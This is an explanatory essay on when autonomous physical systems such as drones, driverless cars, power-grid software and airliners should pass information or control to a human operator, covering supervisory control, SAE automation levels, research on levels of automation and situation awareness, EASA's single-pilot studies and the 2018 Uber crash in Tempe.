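# When a highly autonomous physical system should hand control or information to a trained operator

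## What it means for a person to supervise an autonomous physical system

A cyber-physical system is a system in which software senses and acts on the physical world. Examples include driverless cars, drone fleets, automated ships, power grids and modern airliners. *Designing Human-in-the-Loop Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gil, Albert et al., 2019) describes the cycle that such a system repeats. It monitors itself and its surroundings, identifies events that call for action, decides how to react, plans the response and carries it out. The cycle usually runs without human help, but a sensor may fail, a parked van may block the lane, or the camera software may be unable to tell a swimmer from a log. Designers therefore keep a trained operator available, on board or at a distance. They must decide when the system should call on the operator, what it should hand over, and what it should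 do if no help comes.

People already check a great deal of software, but usually under easier conditions. A bank employee reviewing a loan recommendation can leave the file open overnight without the application changing, and the bank can reopen the file later. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres for every second its operator takes to think. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), who built a multi-drone system for emergency crews called Drone Response, describe two errors that result from this time pressure in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*. People plan with data that has gone stale, sometimes within seconds, and they step in after the machine has finished the action they meant to stop. Some of those actions cannot be undone, such as a drone releasing a parcel.

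The machine may also keep counteracting the person, and it can override a correct human decision simply because its software acts faster and more often. In the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, flight-control software acted on a false reading of the wing's angle to the oncoming air and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. Cleland-Huang and colleagues point out that the designers had not provided a way to detect this conflict. They also describe a milder case, in which sunlight reflecting off a river disturbs a drone's sensors and triggers an automatic landing. The operator sends the drone back up, but the autonomy resumes and the landing starts again. They propose curtailing the drone's autonomy until the operator restores it.

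### Supervisory control

The idea that a person could direct a machine without steering it came from work on remote manipulators, mechanical arms that handle objects in places a person cannot go. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan traces modern manipulators to about 1945, when Argonne National Laboratory developed arms that let an operator outside a shielded "hot cell" handle the radioactive material inside. Electrical and hydraulic drives soon replaced the mechanical linkages, and closed-circuit television replaced the viewing window, so the operator could work from any distance.

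A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth sees the effect of a movement more than two and a half seconds after commanding it. Operators coped with this delay by moving the remote arm a little, stopping, and waiting to see the result. Relaying the arm's contact forces to the operator's hand made control harder, because the delayed forces pushed on the hand that was steering and made the control loop unstable.

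*Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) considers how to control mechanical arms on the Moon and beyond from Earth. To get around the communication delay, it places some of the control at the remote site. The operator sends goals, constraints and plans. A computer beside the arm carries them out using its own sensors, makes fast corrections without the delay, and reports progress, difficulties and, on request, raw sensor data. Sheridan compares the arrangement to a human supervisor directing a subordinate, and gives a second reason for it that is unrelated to space. A gripper that is losing hold of an object needs correcting faster than a distant person can react, even over a perfect link. I suspect this second reason explains why the idea spread so far beyond its original use.

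By the 1980s, this kind of supervision was known as supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defines it as the human activity of "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes in systems that are otherwise automatically controlled", and identifies it in power plants, ship propulsion, aircraft and military command centres. The computer closes the control loop, meaning that it repeatedly reads the sensors, works out a correction and drives the machinery. The person starts the process and adjusts it now and then. Sheridan and Hennessy warned that supervisory control reduces manual work but still depends on human decisions and remains vulnerable to errors in them. They also wrote that industry and government were adopting the new computers whether or not anyone knew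 how to design for the supervisor.

### In the loop and on the loop

A system has a human in the loop if it waits for the operator's decision before acting, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while the operator watches and may intervene.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a river rescue. A drone searches with its camera, finds someone in the water, reports the position, and can deliver a flotation device. With a human in the loop, the drone waits for the operator to approve the delivery. With a human on the loop, it may begin the delivery on its own, and the operator can cancel it.

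If the operator is watching and answers at once, both arrangements produce much the same rescue. They differ when the operator doesn't answer. If the operator is in the loop, the drone doesn't drop the float, and the swimmer may drown even though the drone is working. If the operator is on the loop, the drone drops the float anyway, possibly in the way of a boat crew about to reach the swimmer. The choice depends on which of these mistakes is worse and how long the operator has to prevent it, so it can differ between two tasks of the same drone. For example, the drone needs no approval to search a stretch of water, but it might need approval to drop something there.

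In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-step list of automation levels, reprinted by Gil and colleagues, that puts the two arrangements on neighbouring steps. At step five the computer carries out an action if the human approves. At step six it informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", so an operator who learns of the drop half a second beforehand is not really on the loop.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues would rather go beyond both to a partnership in which the drone and the responder pool what they know and decide together. That sounds right while both are taking part, but the drone still needs a rule for what to do when the responder doesn't answer.

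### What the machine can pass to a person

In the most limited form of handover, the machine gives the operator information, such as an alert, without changing who has control. Drone Response, for instance, can report that a drone has descended eight metres because mist was limiting its view.

A query also requests information the machine lacks. The drone's vision software gives each possible person in the water two scores. One is the probability that the software has classified the object correctly. The other reflects how reliable that probability is, given image noise and any conditions unlike those in the training data. When the reliability is low, the drone raises an alert and asks the operator to look at the video and confirm or reject the sighting. Under an on-the-loop rule, if no answer arrives within a set period, the software logs the failure and responsibility reverts to the drone.

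In a query, the system requests information from the operator but keeps the decision. For example, the operator may answer "Is that a person?", and the system then selects its action using that answer. A question such as "Shall I drop the float?" can look similar on a screen, but it passes a single decision to the operator, and the system carries out whatever the operator chooses.

Full control is the most a system can hand to an operator, and in driving it begins when the operator steers and brakes the vehicle. In the interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021), standards committee chair Barbara Wendling imagines a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car, with a double yellow line to cross. A person in the operations centre can send instructions and let the vehicle make the manoeuvre, which is remote assistance. If the person instead drives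 with a joystick, using the vehicle's cameras to see, that is remote driving, and the person has control in the ordinary sense.

A handover passes either one decision or full control to the operator, while alerts and queries leave control with the machine. Usage varies, and Gil and colleagues use "handover" only for the opposite transfer, from driver to car.

The phrase "human in the loop" blurs these differences, and *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the blurring often benefits whoever is selling the system. The paper distinguishes two meanings of "loop". Someone whose friends keep them "in the loop" receives information and normally need not act on it. In a control loop, readings flow from the sensors and instructions flow back to the machinery, changing what it does. People who hear "human in the loop" think of control, even though the system may give the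 human only information.

Their main target is software that makes or recommends decisions about people. They find no return path there, because the outcome does not routinely flow back to where the information came from. That seems slightly strong, since a bank does eventually learn who defaulted, but nobody uses that information to steer the loan. They grant that robots have had a real loop since Sheridan's diagrams. So for a drone or a car the phrase can be literally true, and it is possible to check whether it is. Someone in an operations centre who watches a live video feed is in the information loop, but joins the control loop only if a command can travel back and take effect before the event is over. Conversely, a driver with both hands on the wheel and eyes on a phone has every means of control but has lost situation awareness, the grasp of what is happening and what comes next.

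Wilson and colleagues make an argument about language and report no measurements of their own, but they cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. In those studies, combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, and the losses occurred in decision tasks. It is unclear how far this finding applies to operators of physical machines, but it is enough to rule out assuming that adding a person must help.

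### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the standard levels of automation for road vehicles, from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a vehicle that drives itself everywhere. The middle levels matter most for supervision, and they differ in who must act when the automation cannot.

- At Level 2 the driver must, at any moment and with or without notice. The car may steer and keep its distance, but the driver has to watch the road throughout, because the system does not promise to detect everything or to give a warning. Wendling puts Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise here.
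- At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat must, once the system asks. Until then that person may do something else. The vehicle has to manage every safety-critical and time-critical situation itself before it passes control. It may sometimes manage to pull over unaided, but it cannot guarantee this. Wendling's example is a failure on a bridge with no shoulder.
- At Level 4 the vehicle must. It has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop off the road, without anyone's help, though only within the area and conditions its designers chose. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, takes Waymo's robotaxis as the current example.

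A Level 4 vehicle may still receive human help. According to Wendling, a vehicle stuck behind a double-parked car may ask for remote assistance and stay at Level 4, whereas one that relies on remote driving to get past is at Level 3. If nobody answers a Level 4 vehicle's request, its passengers may be stuck in the road for a while, but the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without an answer.

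Even specialists get the levels wrong. Gil and colleagues describe Autopilot as Level 3, but in the same passage they require its driver to stay attentive at all times, which makes it Level 2 by SAE's test. Wendling states bluntly that there is no level between the two, despite the marketing term "Level 2-Plus". SAE International's one-page chart for the public, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), states that "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel.

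A level describes the role that the design assigns to a person, and SAE International states that a driver who neglects to monitor the road still has the role of driver. The level therefore shows who is supposed to act, but not whether that person can.

### When an operator can actually help

Gil and colleagues' design for an autonomous car sets unusually explicit conditions for handing control to a person. When the car detects that it is about to leave the conditions it can handle, such as on the approach to a city, it may pass control only to someone who is able to drive and is in the driver's seat, paying close attention, with hands on the wheel and the radio not too loud. The person has ten seconds to take over. If the handover fails, a fallback plan drives the car to a minimal risk condition. The team built a prototype and tested whether it behaved as specified. Those tests cannot show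 that ten seconds is enough for a real driver, or that a driver the car classes as paying "high attention" has understood the situation.

The same demands apply to a drone pilot or a grid controller. The machine has to request help at the right moment. This is hard because it must detect problems early, and if it asks about everything, the operator soon answers without looking. The operator has to know enough about the situation to give a useful answer, and the answer has to arrive before the physical process makes it irrelevant. The operator must not already be busy, for example with another vehicle. The operator must also be competent at a task that people rarely perform when the automation is good. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation" centres on this last difficulty.

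Supervision depends on all five of these conditions. As an illustration, if each held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). In practice, the conditions do not fail independently. When a storm stops six vehicles at once, their one operator is busy, badly informed and slow at the same time. This clustering raises the average above 77 percent, but it concentrates the failures in the hours when the machines most need help.

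## How much work to leave with the operator

An operator's ability to help in an emergency depends partly on what they were doing just before it. Most research on automation has assumed that an operator who has spent the last hour making decisions can help more than one who has spent it watching a screen. Designers choose between these roles when they divide the work between the operator and the system.

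Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step list describes the division of work between person and computer on a single scale, from the person deciding everything to the computer deciding everything. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) used four scales, one for each stage of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set each stage at a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

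### Two designs for one control room

Suppose a storm knocks out one of two parallel transmission lines. Its power shifts to the other line, which can carry the overload for about fifteen minutes before its conductors heat up and sag too close to the trees. The remedy is to lower output at one power station and raise it at another or, if that is too slow, to disconnect some customers. Here are two imaginary designs for the control room.

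| Stage | Advisory design | Automatic design |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software collects readings from the whole region and sorts the alarms by urgency | Software reads the flow and switch positions on these two lines; the operator looks up the rest |
| Analysing it | Software forecasts when the line will reach its limit and what would fail next | Software checks the flow against a fixed limit; the operator works out what it means |
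| Choosing | The operator decides which stations to adjust | Software looks up a response that engineers stored in advance |
| Acting | The operator sends the new settings to the stations | Software disconnects a generator within a second |

The advisory design gathers and analyses more of the information, while the automatic design makes and carries out more of the decisions, so neither is simply more automated than the other.

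The advisory and automatic software also fail differently. If a faulty signal still shows the lost line in service, the advisory software underestimates the danger. An operator who trusts its forecast may do the same, but one who is comparing power stations has a fair chance of noticing that the flows do not add up. The automatic software does nothing in this case, and the operator who eventually spots the overload must work out the situation from raw readings, with part of the fifteen minutes already gone.

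Parasuraman and colleagues judge a proposed level of automation mainly by its effect on the operator's workload, situation awareness, skill, and complacency, which means checking too little because the machine is usually right. They also consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. In the control room, the potential harm alone would justify treating the two remedies differently. Software might shift output between stations by itself, since the operator can shift it back, but cutting off a district with a hospital in it seems to call for a person's decision.

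### What more automation costs when it fails

One design has a higher degree of automation than another if it automates some stage further and no stage less. This definition can't be used to rank the two control rooms described above. But if engineers extend the advisory design with software that picks the power stations, the new design has a higher degree of automation than the original.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues used rankings of this kind to pool 18 experiments, in a meta-analysis that Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), later summarised and defended. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The team ranked the conditions by degree and by result, and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It is +1 when the rankings agree completely, −1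 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. With a higher degree of automation, the average tau was:

- +0.51 for performance while the automation worked (16 experiments)
- −0.34 for performance after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (9 experiments)
- −0.29 for situation awareness (11 experiments)
- −0.24 for workload, so operators found the work somewhat lighter (12 experiments)

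Wickens and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They worked with ranks because few of the original papers had reported effect sizes, so their numbers measure how consistently results moved in one direction and cannot be converted into seconds lost or errors made.

The most useful result for a designer concerns the step from analysing to choosing. In six experiments that compared designs on either side of that step, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch's team suggested that this is because people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. They advised leaving the operator some part in choosing and acting wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern. The correlation is shaky, however, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both used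 students.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), an experiment with a simulated weapons task, gives the advice some independent support. In one arrangement, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. People responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. Tracking was least accurate when they did everything by hand, so partial automation helped them while leaving them the decision.

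*To automate or not to automate* (2023) advocates a stricter rule, the "cliff-edge" principle, under which designers hold automation back until it can take over the task completely. This would avoid systems in which a machine does nearly everything and a person must step in when it fails. The principle seems to rule out SAE Level 3, where the car drives until it prompts the driver to take over. It is hard to know when a machine is ready, though, because developers learn much of what it cannot do by running it with a person standing by.

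### Licensed operators in realistic control rooms

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubt that the lumberjack effect holds in complex workplaces. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments used anyone but students. Those four tested military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and show no clear pattern. Only one of them, with the controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. This is too little evidence to either establish or refute the effect among experts.

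Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, revisited older experiments in nuclear control-room simulators. In one from 2009, automation that the operators had never used brought a plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. Process experts searched the recordings for moments when a crew had lost track and examined 17 probable cases. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected deterioration had not occurred.

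Two experiments from 2002 varied the automation of operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions that nuclear crews follow. In the first, at a simulator run by the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. Most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the procedure software.

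The second experiment became the centre of the dispute when Jamieson and Skraaning published it as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight licensed crews each worked through four versions of a scenario, with the procedure software at a different degree of automation in each, from manual upwards. They began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. A later disturbance brought the relief system into use, and an automatic reactor shutdown then triggered it again. Each time, the crew needed to close a separate block valve quickly to stop the plant losing coolant.

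More automation had no significant effect on workload or on how the crews dealt with the failure. Their situation awareness score went up, although it was predicted to go down.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so there was nothing to compare the crews' results with. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning had given that little weight. A valve in the plant failed, while the procedure software kept working. The awareness questionnaire, which operators filled in after the scenario, asked how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

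Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and answered further critics in a rejoinder (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024). They answer the statistical criticism well. They added data from two more scenarios, which raised the estimated statistical power to 94 percent, and still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). A large effect would probably have shown up. They also note that the stuck valve stopped the software from moving to its next step, so the crew did lose the automation's help.

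Their defence of the questionnaire is weaker. It was developed from an eye-tracking measure whose scores had correlated moderately with an established awareness test, but that correlation supports the eye-tracking measure rather than the questionnaire. They also suggest that unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation could explain the crews' own reports. That is possible, but licensed operators who say they are losing track of what is happening deserve more attention than this.

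Expertise may account for part of the gap between the two bodies of evidence. Students with a few hours' training know the task mainly through the automated display and have little to rely on when it fails, whereas licensed operators know the plant itself, have procedures to follow and can check a reading with a colleague. But the EDF experiment found no failure effect either, even though its participants were mostly unlicensed and worked alone. The tasks and failures also differed. Separating these explanations would require giving novices and experts the same task and the same failure, which nobody in this dispute has done.

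The type of failure a study simulates may matter as much as the people it tests. Skraaning and Jamieson complain that laboratories mostly switch the automation off without explanation, whereas real automation often fails because a sensor feeds it bad data or two automatic systems work against each other. They cite a review of driving research by Kanaan and Donmez, who sorted 93 simulated failures from 164 studies and found only two studies with such failures. This evidence gives designers reason to test any plan to automate the choosing stage, but no reliable way to predict how much it will impair a trained crew's performance.

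### Letting the division change

So far the division of work has been fixed. The designer picks a level of automation, and it stays the same even at three in the morning or during a storm. *What to Automate* (2013) traces many of automation's unexpected losses in efficiency and safety to this practice. The alternatives are adaptive automation, which changes its own share of the work in response to the operator's state or performance, or to circumstances, and adaptable automation, in which the operator makes the change.

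In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested whether temporarily giving people back an automated task helped them monitor the automation afterwards. People in a simulated cockpit steered and managed fuel while automation watched the engines, and they had to notice when it missed a fault. They did this poorly over the first 40 minutes. The software then returned the engine task to one group for ten minutes, and to members of a second group only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. A comparison group kept the automation throughout. Once the automation resumed, the first two groups caught significantly more of its failures than the comparison group.

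Adaptive automation can also take work away from the operator. In an experiment by Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell (2007), people supervised simulated drones while a neural network estimated their mental workload from physiological signals. Help given when the network detected overload improved performance more than help given at random moments. Performance improved further when the trigger suited the individual rather than the group average.

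The best-known tests of adaptable automation used a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of robots. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) let players direct their robots by calling "plays" (ready-made group behaviours such as patrolling a border) or by setting each robot's route by hand. Players did better when they could use both methods than when they had only one, though their workload was slightly higher. Flexible control helped people supervising four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight.

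That last result shows the weakness of adaptable automation, which is that the operator has to adjust it and has the least time to do so when the adjustment would help most. Adaptive automation adjusts itself, but it can change the operator's responsibilities unasked, sometimes because the software misinterpreted the operator's heartbeat. With fixed automation, everyone knows who does what, which makes training and certification easier. The 1996 experiment suggests a sensible compromise for long quiet periods, in which the division of work stays stable and the software hands some work back on a schedule the operator knows. A grid operator could choose the power stations for part of each shift, with the software ready to take over if a storm arrives.

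### Methods for dividing the work

Designers often find levels of automation hard to apply. In the 2018 critique, Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US Federal Aviation Administration working group on airlines whose policies had described cockpit automation as a strict series of levels. Several airlines dropped this approach after some experience with it. A pilot can engage the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer in many combinations, which do not form a single order from less to more automation. Jamieson also attended a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where the speaker asked whether anyone had found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

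Process experts had sorted six nuclear simulator scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting from logs of controllers, safety interlocks and manual actions, but they could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

Sheridan, who helped invent the levels of automation, doubts that dividing work between people and machines can become a science. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he expects the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) still proposes using levels, together with reusable patterns of teamwork, as a shared language for design.

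Other methods start by analyzing the work. Idaho National Laboratory is exploring a four-part approach by Roth and colleagues for US nuclear plants. Analysts study what the job demands, draw up several ways of sharing it between people and automation, examine what each side would need from the other, and compare the trade-offs. In the grid example, analysts would find in the third part that the operator cannot choose well without the software's forecast, and that the forecast depends on switch signals that someone has to check.

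Software engineers have their own methods for cyber-physical systems. Cleland-Huang and colleagues, who built the rescue drones, specify what the drone and the responder must know about each other at each step of the system's repeating cycle, which closely matches the four stages. Gil and colleagues' car design concentrates on the moment of transfer. Both methods force a designer to write down what the person is supposed to do, but only trials with people can show whether a real person will manage it.

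### Removing a pilot from the cruise

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recently considered whether one pilot could fly the cruise alone on long flights while the other slept. Aircraft manufacturers had proposed this, under the name extended minimum-crew operations, so that airlines would need fewer pilots on board. EASA commissioned a study from the Dutch and German aerospace centres on whether it could be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty.

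European rules already allow something similar on a small scale. During a "controlled rest", one pilot may sleep in the seat for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to wake up fully. The new proposal would extend the time the other pilot spends alone to as much as 150 minutes. The autopilot would do much the same work as before, but the pilot would have no colleague to notice a mistake, take the radio or disagree.

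*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich over nine days in September 2024. The captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario, on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, a passenger fell ill and slowly got worse. The cabin crew's calls were deliberately vague, and no procedure told the pilot when to fetch the captain. In the other scenario, two faults in a row led to a double hydraulic failure and a long list of checks.

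The captain returned about two minutes after the pilot pressed the call button, but was not allowed to touch anything or take part in decisions for the first 15 minutes after the pilot ended the solo period. This was because people think poorly just after waking, which is called sleep inertia.

Most crews had difficulty keeping to the fixed waiting time. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, record that several pilots thought it was artificial and would not work in real flying, especially when the person waiting was in command. Their objection is understandable, because the design brings back the most senior person on board in an emergency and then requires that person to watch without acting.

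Researchers studied sleep inertia, fatigue and boredom in a separate A320 simulator experiment. Crews reported trouble working as a team again after a solo period ended early, partly because one pilot had just woken up and had been out of touch for so long. They had no set procedure for briefing each other, and having one might help. The researchers saw no effect of sleep inertia on the crews' performance, but according to earlier literature it can last up to 35 minutes, which would make the 15-minute rule too short as well as too hard to follow.

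These small tests were meant to find problems, not to measure how often they would occur. In the A350 tests, the captains waited in a briefing room or a coffee bar instead of sleeping, and both pilots knew that something would cut the solo period short. A tired pilot alone over the Atlantic who wasn't expecting a problem could well do worse. Systems designed to support a lone pilot might improve performance, but manufacturers had not given the researchers details of these systems, so they could not estimate by how much.

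According to the study, an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated" (quoted in African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*). This leaves open whether better equipment could supply the missing proof. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that today's cockpits could not adequately reduce: a pilot becoming incapacitated, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking.

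EASA then paused its work on new rules. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, the agency first wants cockpits to have systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide automatic safety backups. So in late 2026 large European airliners still need two pilots, and manufacturers have to show that a machine can do what the second pilot does.

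## How operators lose track of an automated system and what keeps them informed

In the European simulator tests, the pilots who came back to the cockpit could fly the aircraft well, but they had missed what happened while they were away. An operator can fall behind in much the same way without leaving the seat. Such an operator lacks situation awareness. People perform worse when they must take over from automation they were only watching, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, shaped the study of both situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem.

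### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant parts of the surroundings, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) treats this division as the standard one.

Suppose an operator is supervising one drone as it searches a river. At the first level, the operator sees that the battery is at 42 percent and falling by four points a minute, and that the wind has picked up. At the second, the operator understands that flying home against this wind will take five minutes and use 20 points, and that the rules require another 10 in reserve. At the third, the operator expects the drone to reach that 30 percent limit in three minutes, before it finishes the current stretch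 of bank, and can decide now whether to send a replacement.

An operator who reads the battery gauge but forgets the wind has the first level without the second. Nguyen and colleagues describe how a gap like this can grow unnoticed. A pilot's picture of the situation begins to drift from reality, and the pilot fits each new event into it until one doesn't fit. The pilot then has to rebuild the picture in whatever time is left. Similarly, an operator who believes the drone is flying home may blame the wind for its slow progress when it has actually stopped to circle a log.

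### Measuring what an operator knows

The most direct test is to stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens, ask the operator questions and score the answers against what was really happening. Endsley's version is called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used it with pilots supervising simulated drones that inspected buildings. The questions covered perception (which buildings had drones working on them), understanding (why certain drones had stopped) and projection (how many drones were likely to stop within the next minute).

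Freezing a simulation and blanking the screens to question operators partly tests their memory. A competent operator may not memorise a number that is always on display, since it takes a second to look up. Freezing also interrupts the work, and the method cannot be used in real flight.

Experimenters can instead ask the operator questions while the task continues, and record both the answer and how long it took. This method works outside a simulator, but asking about drone four's battery makes the operator look at drone four, which improves the awareness being measured. Experimenters also have to prepare sensible questions for unpredicted events.

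Ratings are cheaper. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people fill in a short questionnaire after the task, and the experimenter combines their answers:

SA = U − (D − S)

Here U is how well people felt they understood the situation, D is how much attention it demanded and S is how much attention they could supply. A more demanding task therefore lowers someone's score even if they know as much as before. People also cannot mark themselves down for something they never noticed, and those who did well tend to assume that their awareness was good. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which freeze questions captured how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART ratings were more closely related to how confident they felt.

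Eye trackers record where an operator looks without interrupting the work, but they do not show whether the operator took in what was there. People sometimes look straight at a warning without seeing it. Observers' ratings and performance scores are even less direct measures of what the operator understands. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an expert may perform well with a poor grasp of the situation, and that a novice may understand it and still handle it badly.

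### How awareness fades

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep noticing rare events over a long watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in small, regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour. Monitoring can bore and overload an operator at the same time. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, add that a monitor often has more to watch than the manual operator did, because automation takes over the controls but leaves a person responsible for many more readings.

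Overreliance, or complacency, can lead an operator to stop checking the right screen, whereas a tired operator may be looking at it and still miss the change. Kaber and Endsley cite the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet at Detroit, which killed all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the wing flaps for take-off and relied on an automatic warning to catch such mistakes, but the warning system had failed.

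It is hard to say how much checking would have been enough. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that operators are complacent only if they check less often than the machine's record justifies. By that standard, an operator who rarely checks very reliable automation may be behaving sensibly until it fails, but the designer needs the operator to be able to take over then. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review by Endsley, calls this problem the automation conundrum, in which operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over as a system becomes more capable and reliable.

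Even an alert and suitably sceptical operator can lose track of a system by watching instead of acting. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants did a navigation task under five arrangements, from making every decision unaided to leaving all of them to an expert system, a program that recommends choices. When the program failed and participants had to decide for themselves, those with lower situation awareness took longer. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

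Under full automation, participants perceived the facts about as well as before but understood them less well, which is why Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive thinking was the most likely cause. Someone choosing a route has to work out how a delay affects it, but someone watching a program choose can notice the delay without thinking through its effects. Vigilance may still matter in real operations, because a laboratory session poorly reproduces conditions such as the fifth hour of a night shift.

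Automation can also remove physical cues. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust, so the crew did not feel the growing pull on the controls. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered control.

The last cause, mode confusion, can affect even an operator who is paying full attention. A mode is a setting that changes what the machine does with the same command. In 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into high ground near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew might have intended a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as 3,300 feet a minute, which is far steeper. The river drone that resumed its landing after the operator had sent it back up can cause similar confusion,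 because the operator may think the command has switched off the automatic landing when it has only interrupted it.

### The test driver in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was paying the trained operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

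The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, it treated her as a new object and did not use her earlier positions, so it never identified that she was crossing. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the software to delay hard braking for one second at that point, in case the detection was false and to give the operator time to take control.

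The operator looked down towards her phone about six seconds before the impact. She looked up with one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman. The car was moving at about 45 miles an hour and travelled roughly 100 metres while the operator was looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to avoid hitting her.

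Records from a video service showed a television programme streaming to the operator's account throughout the trip, and the cabin camera showed her looking down for nearly a third of it. Earlier that evening, she had passed the same spot while looking away from the road for 26.5 seconds straight. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber had given her an award for her performance a few months before.

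The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That description seems a little generous, since starting a television programme at the wheel is a decision rather than a gradual loss of attention. But the NTSB also found that Uber had made such a decision easy. Until the previous autumn, a second employee had sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber removed this person to run more cars and gave the driver a tablet for the notes, so the only remaining monitor sometimes had to look away from the road as part of the job.

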